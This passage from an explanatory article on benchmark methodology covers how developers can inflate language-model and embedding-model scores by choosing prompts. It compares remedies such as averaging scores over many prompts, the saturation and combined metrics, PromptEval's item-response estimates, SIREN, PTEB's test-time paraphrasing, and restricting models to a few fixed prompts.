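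Some benchmarks compromise by publishing only half their items. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, does this. A model that scores much higher on the public half may have trained on it. Choosing a prompt for its lucky score on the public items would also widen the gap between the halves, but usually by too little to detect. With 500 items in each half and 70% accuracy, the gap has a standard error of about 2.9 points, twice the 1.4 points that a developer could expect to gain by luck from trying ten prompts.

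Embedding models have a hidden test too. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, mention RTEB, a retrieval benchmark with private test sets.

### Averaging over many prompts

All the methods so far produce a score for one prompt. People who object that best-prompt scores overstate a model's performance would rather test it with many prompts and report the average score or the whole distribution.

*State of What Art?* proposes several metrics for this, each for a different purpose. The best score is the highest over the set of prompts, and it suits a company that will build one application around one carefully chosen prompt. The average score is for developers who want to show how well a new model copes with different wordings. The other two combine them, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

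saturation = 1 − (best − average)

combined score = saturation × best

Saturation is close to 1 when the best prompt scores barely higher than the average prompt. The combined score is meant for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, where both peak performance and reliability matter.

Suppose model A averages 0.72 over a set of prompts and scores 0.74 with its best prompt, while model B averages 0.70 and scores 0.75 with its best.

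| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.74 | 0.75 | B |
| Average score | 0.72 | 0.70 | A |
| Saturation | 0.98 | 0.95 | A |
| Combined score | 0.725 | 0.713 | A |

B's developer would want to publish the best score, while A's developer would prefer either of the others. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose the metric in advance, or developers will pick the metric that favors their model instead of picking the prompt that does.

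Real results can differ much more than this. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared first place among 16 models with a best score of 0.74, but they averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores were therefore about 0.32 and 0.30. Averages that low on such a simple task suggest that the marking script rejected many of the replies. If it did, the averages reflect the script as much as the models, and the benchmark needs better marking before its scores are averaged.

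If a model averages 0.85 over a large set of prompts and its best score rises from 0.95 to 0.97 while the average stays the same, its combined score falls slightly, from 0.855 to 0.854, because the penalty for inconsistency outweighs the gain in the best score. This removes the reward for finding one exceptional prompt, but it also means the combined score can fall when a model has improved.

### A benchmark that uses these metrics

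In *Evalita-LLM*, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) adopted the best, average and combined scores for a benchmark of ten Italian tasks. They wrote six prompt templates for the multiple-choice tasks. Two ask a plain question, two add a list of lettered answers, and two turn the question into a statement for the model to complete. One of each pair also starts with a short description of the task. They used only four templates for tasks where the model writes text, such as a summary, because those tasks take much more computing.

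Some prompt templates list the answer options, which gives the model information that other templates don't. A score averaged over templates therefore depends on how many of each kind the benchmark includes.

Magnini and colleagues tried their prompts on six models during development and replaced any that worked poorly on all of them. That is sensible, but a developer who chooses the prompts can also inflate the average, and this is almost as hard to notice as inflating a best score. In an earlier example, nine prompts scored 71% and one scored 61%, for an average of 70%. Dropping the low-scoring prompt raises the average to 71% without any change to the model.

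The benchmark's maintainers can prevent prompt hacking by choosing the prompts themselves, ideally after the developer has submitted the model. They may not need to check every prompt. In *State of What Art?*, 10% to 16% of the automatically generated instructions were wrong for the task, but leaving them in had almost no effect on the models' rankings on any metric.

All models should get the same prompts, and nobody should be able to ask for a new set. If the real effects of prompts on the score have a standard deviation of three points (s = 3 in the earlier notation), the average over ten random prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. A developer who could submit five times, with a new set of prompts each time, and keep the best result would gain about 1.1 points on average.

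The usual objection to testing with many prompts is the compute required, since 40 prompts take 40 times as many runs. Retrieval with embedding models takes less, because evaluators can reuse the document vectors and recompute only the query vectors for each prompt. For classification and clustering, they would have to process every text again.

### Estimating many scores from few answers

For models that write answers, Maia Polo and colleagues developed a cheaper method called PromptEval. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from a sample of questions of known difficulty. Here each prompt takes the place of a student. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer to item j with prompt i is

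P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ measures how well the prompt works and βⱼ how hard the item is. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If θᵢ is one unit higher, it is 73%.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small sample of prompt–item pairs, so that every prompt gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of prompts.
2. Run the model on those pairs and mark the answers.
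3. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the results. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that similar prompts inform each other's estimates.
4. Estimate each prompt's score from its observed answers and the predicted probabilities for the items it wasn't tested on.

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median of the estimated scores as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. One run can therefore provide both the typical score that critics of best-prompt scores want and the high score that defenders want. Testing 100 templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores with about 28,000, as many as two ordinary runs. The median takes the fewest answers to estimate, with more needed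 for the extremes.

PromptEval needs a score for each item, which makes it hard to use for some embedding tasks. Sentence similarity, for example, is scored by a rank correlation over the whole dataset, so individual items don't get their own scores.

Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts remains open. They also used PromptEval to look for the best prompt in a large set, and the prompts it found scored closer to the top score than those found by an earlier method. A developer could therefore use it for prompt hacking without testing every prompt in full.

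### Why a distribution doesn't correct for selection

PromptEval estimates how each prompt would score on the benchmark's own items. If it had the model's answer to every item under every prompt, it would reproduce those scores exactly, including any differences due to luck. If all the prompts were equally good and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.92 points, as in the earlier example, the 95th percentile would be about 1.5 points above the median, even though an expert choosing among those prompts could do no better than a novice.

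Reporting the median score across prompts is much safer than reporting the best, because good and bad luck mostly cancel. But if an optimiser wrote the prompts using the same benchmark items, even the median may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues compared PromptEval with their own method, SIREN, which averages a shortlist's scores on items not used to set the weights. They used mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and shortlists from the DSPy optimiser. They varied how many of the prompt–item pairs PromptEval could use and took its highest estimated score. The table gives the average error over 11 models, as a range across four search budgets.

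| Method | Pairs used | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEval | 5% | −8.75 to −8.15 |
| PromptEval | 10% | −5.20 to −4.59 |
| PromptEval | 20% to 80% | +1.48 to +1.95 |
| PromptEval | 100% | +1.33 to +1.52 |
| SIREN | 100% | −0.09 to −0.03 |

The comparison again measures error against SIREN's own weighted average, which helps make SIREN look far more accurate than PromptEval. With all the pairs, PromptEval returns the highest measured score, so most of its error of about 1.4 points is the difference between the best prompt's score and a typical prompt's score.

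The large negative errors are a failure, but they occurred in conditions that PromptEval wasn't designed for. Zhang and colleagues used its simplest version on short lists of prompts. With ten prompts, 5% of the prompt-item pairs is an average of one answer for every two items, so the method has no information about many of the items. With 100 prompts, 5% would be an average of five answers per item.

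The comparison shows that the two methods solve different problems. PromptEval reduces the computing needed to score a fixed set of prompts. Anyone who then picks the highest-scoring prompt still needs to test it on new items to find out how good it is.

### Paraphrasing at test time

Frank and Afli keep the prompt fixed and change the test items. Their benchmark, PTEB, has a language model rewrite the texts in MTEB datasets each time someone runs the test, then averages the results of six runs. For retrieval, it rewrites only the queries, because rewriting all the documents would take too long. The labels stay the same, so an embedding model that responds to meaning should score about as well as it did on the original texts.

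Scores for five embedding models fell by an average of 3.9 points on nine English sentence-similarity datasets and by 5.8 points on a task of sorting bank customers' messages. Rankings also changed. On the STS12 dataset, Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 81.4 to 67.2, which moved it from first place to third.

Some of the drop in scores may come from bad paraphrases. Human raters scored the similarity between paraphrases and originals at 4.05 out of 5 on average across eight languages, but at only 3.34 in Hausa, where 13% of pairs scored zero. In a first check on one dataset, the paraphrasing models that changed more words tended to cause larger drops.

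PTEB corrects for models having learned the wording of the test, but it does not prevent prompt hacking, because it uses each model's own instructions where they exist and a developer can still choose them. It should remove the advantage of a prompt that does well only because of the exact wording of certain items, but a prompt that suits the dataset's topics or labels would keep its advantage.

Silver passes on a suggestion from Nishanth Kumar that researchers ask a language model to paraphrase their prompt and report both results. If a chosen prompt scores 75.6% and its paraphrases average 74.2%, readers can see how much the score depends on the exact wording. This fits the critics' view, but if a model was trained on one particular instruction, the paraphrases' average would understate how well it works for users who copy that instruction.

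Random paraphrasing also lets researchers choose which run to report. On BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, one model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Someone who ran PTEB six times and published the best run would gain about 2.8 points on BIOSSES, compared with 0.1 on SICK-R, where scores varied much less. Rewording the paraphrasing prompt changed another average by up to 0.9 points. To prevent this kind of selection, the benchmark would have to fix the paraphrasing model, its prompt and the number of runs.

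Running several versions takes a modest amount of computing time. The model that Frank and Afli chose processes a short text in about a quarter of a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so six versions of 10,000 texts would take about four and a half hours.

### Models with a few set prompts

Developers can also design a model to limit how much they can raise its score by choosing a prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend either making models less sensitive to wording or restricting them to a limited set of prompts, as the Jina v5 series of embedding models does. A model might have one prompt each for search queries, documents and classification, and use the same three on every dataset.

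This way of reporting scores satisfies both critics and defenders of best-prompt scores if users have the same few prompts. The typical prompt and the best prompt are then the same, and the published score describes what users will run.

Using the same prompt across several datasets also leaves much less to gain from a search, because a wording that helps on one dataset may hurt on another. Suppose a developer tries ten wordings on the 41 datasets of MTEB's English edition, with s = 3 and independent effects across datasets. Ignoring luck, choosing a separate prompt for each dataset raises the overall average by about 4.6 points, compared with about 1.9 points for one prompt per task type (there are seven) and 0.7 for a single prompt for everything. Similar tasks probably respond to wording in similar ways, so the real gain from one prompt per task type would be somewhat higher.

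Maia Polo and colleagues tested models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. For most models, the best and worst templates differed by around ten points within a single subject. When they averaged scores over all 57 subjects, the differences were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

Restricting a model to general instructions makes it less flexible. An instruction to classify a text doesn't specify whether to sort it by topic, urgency or sentiment, and users can't add that detail. By accepting only one prompt per task type from each contributor, benchmarks could get much of the benefit without restricting the models themselves. MTEB's software already supports prompts for each task type, so the maintainers would only have to stop accepting more specific ones.
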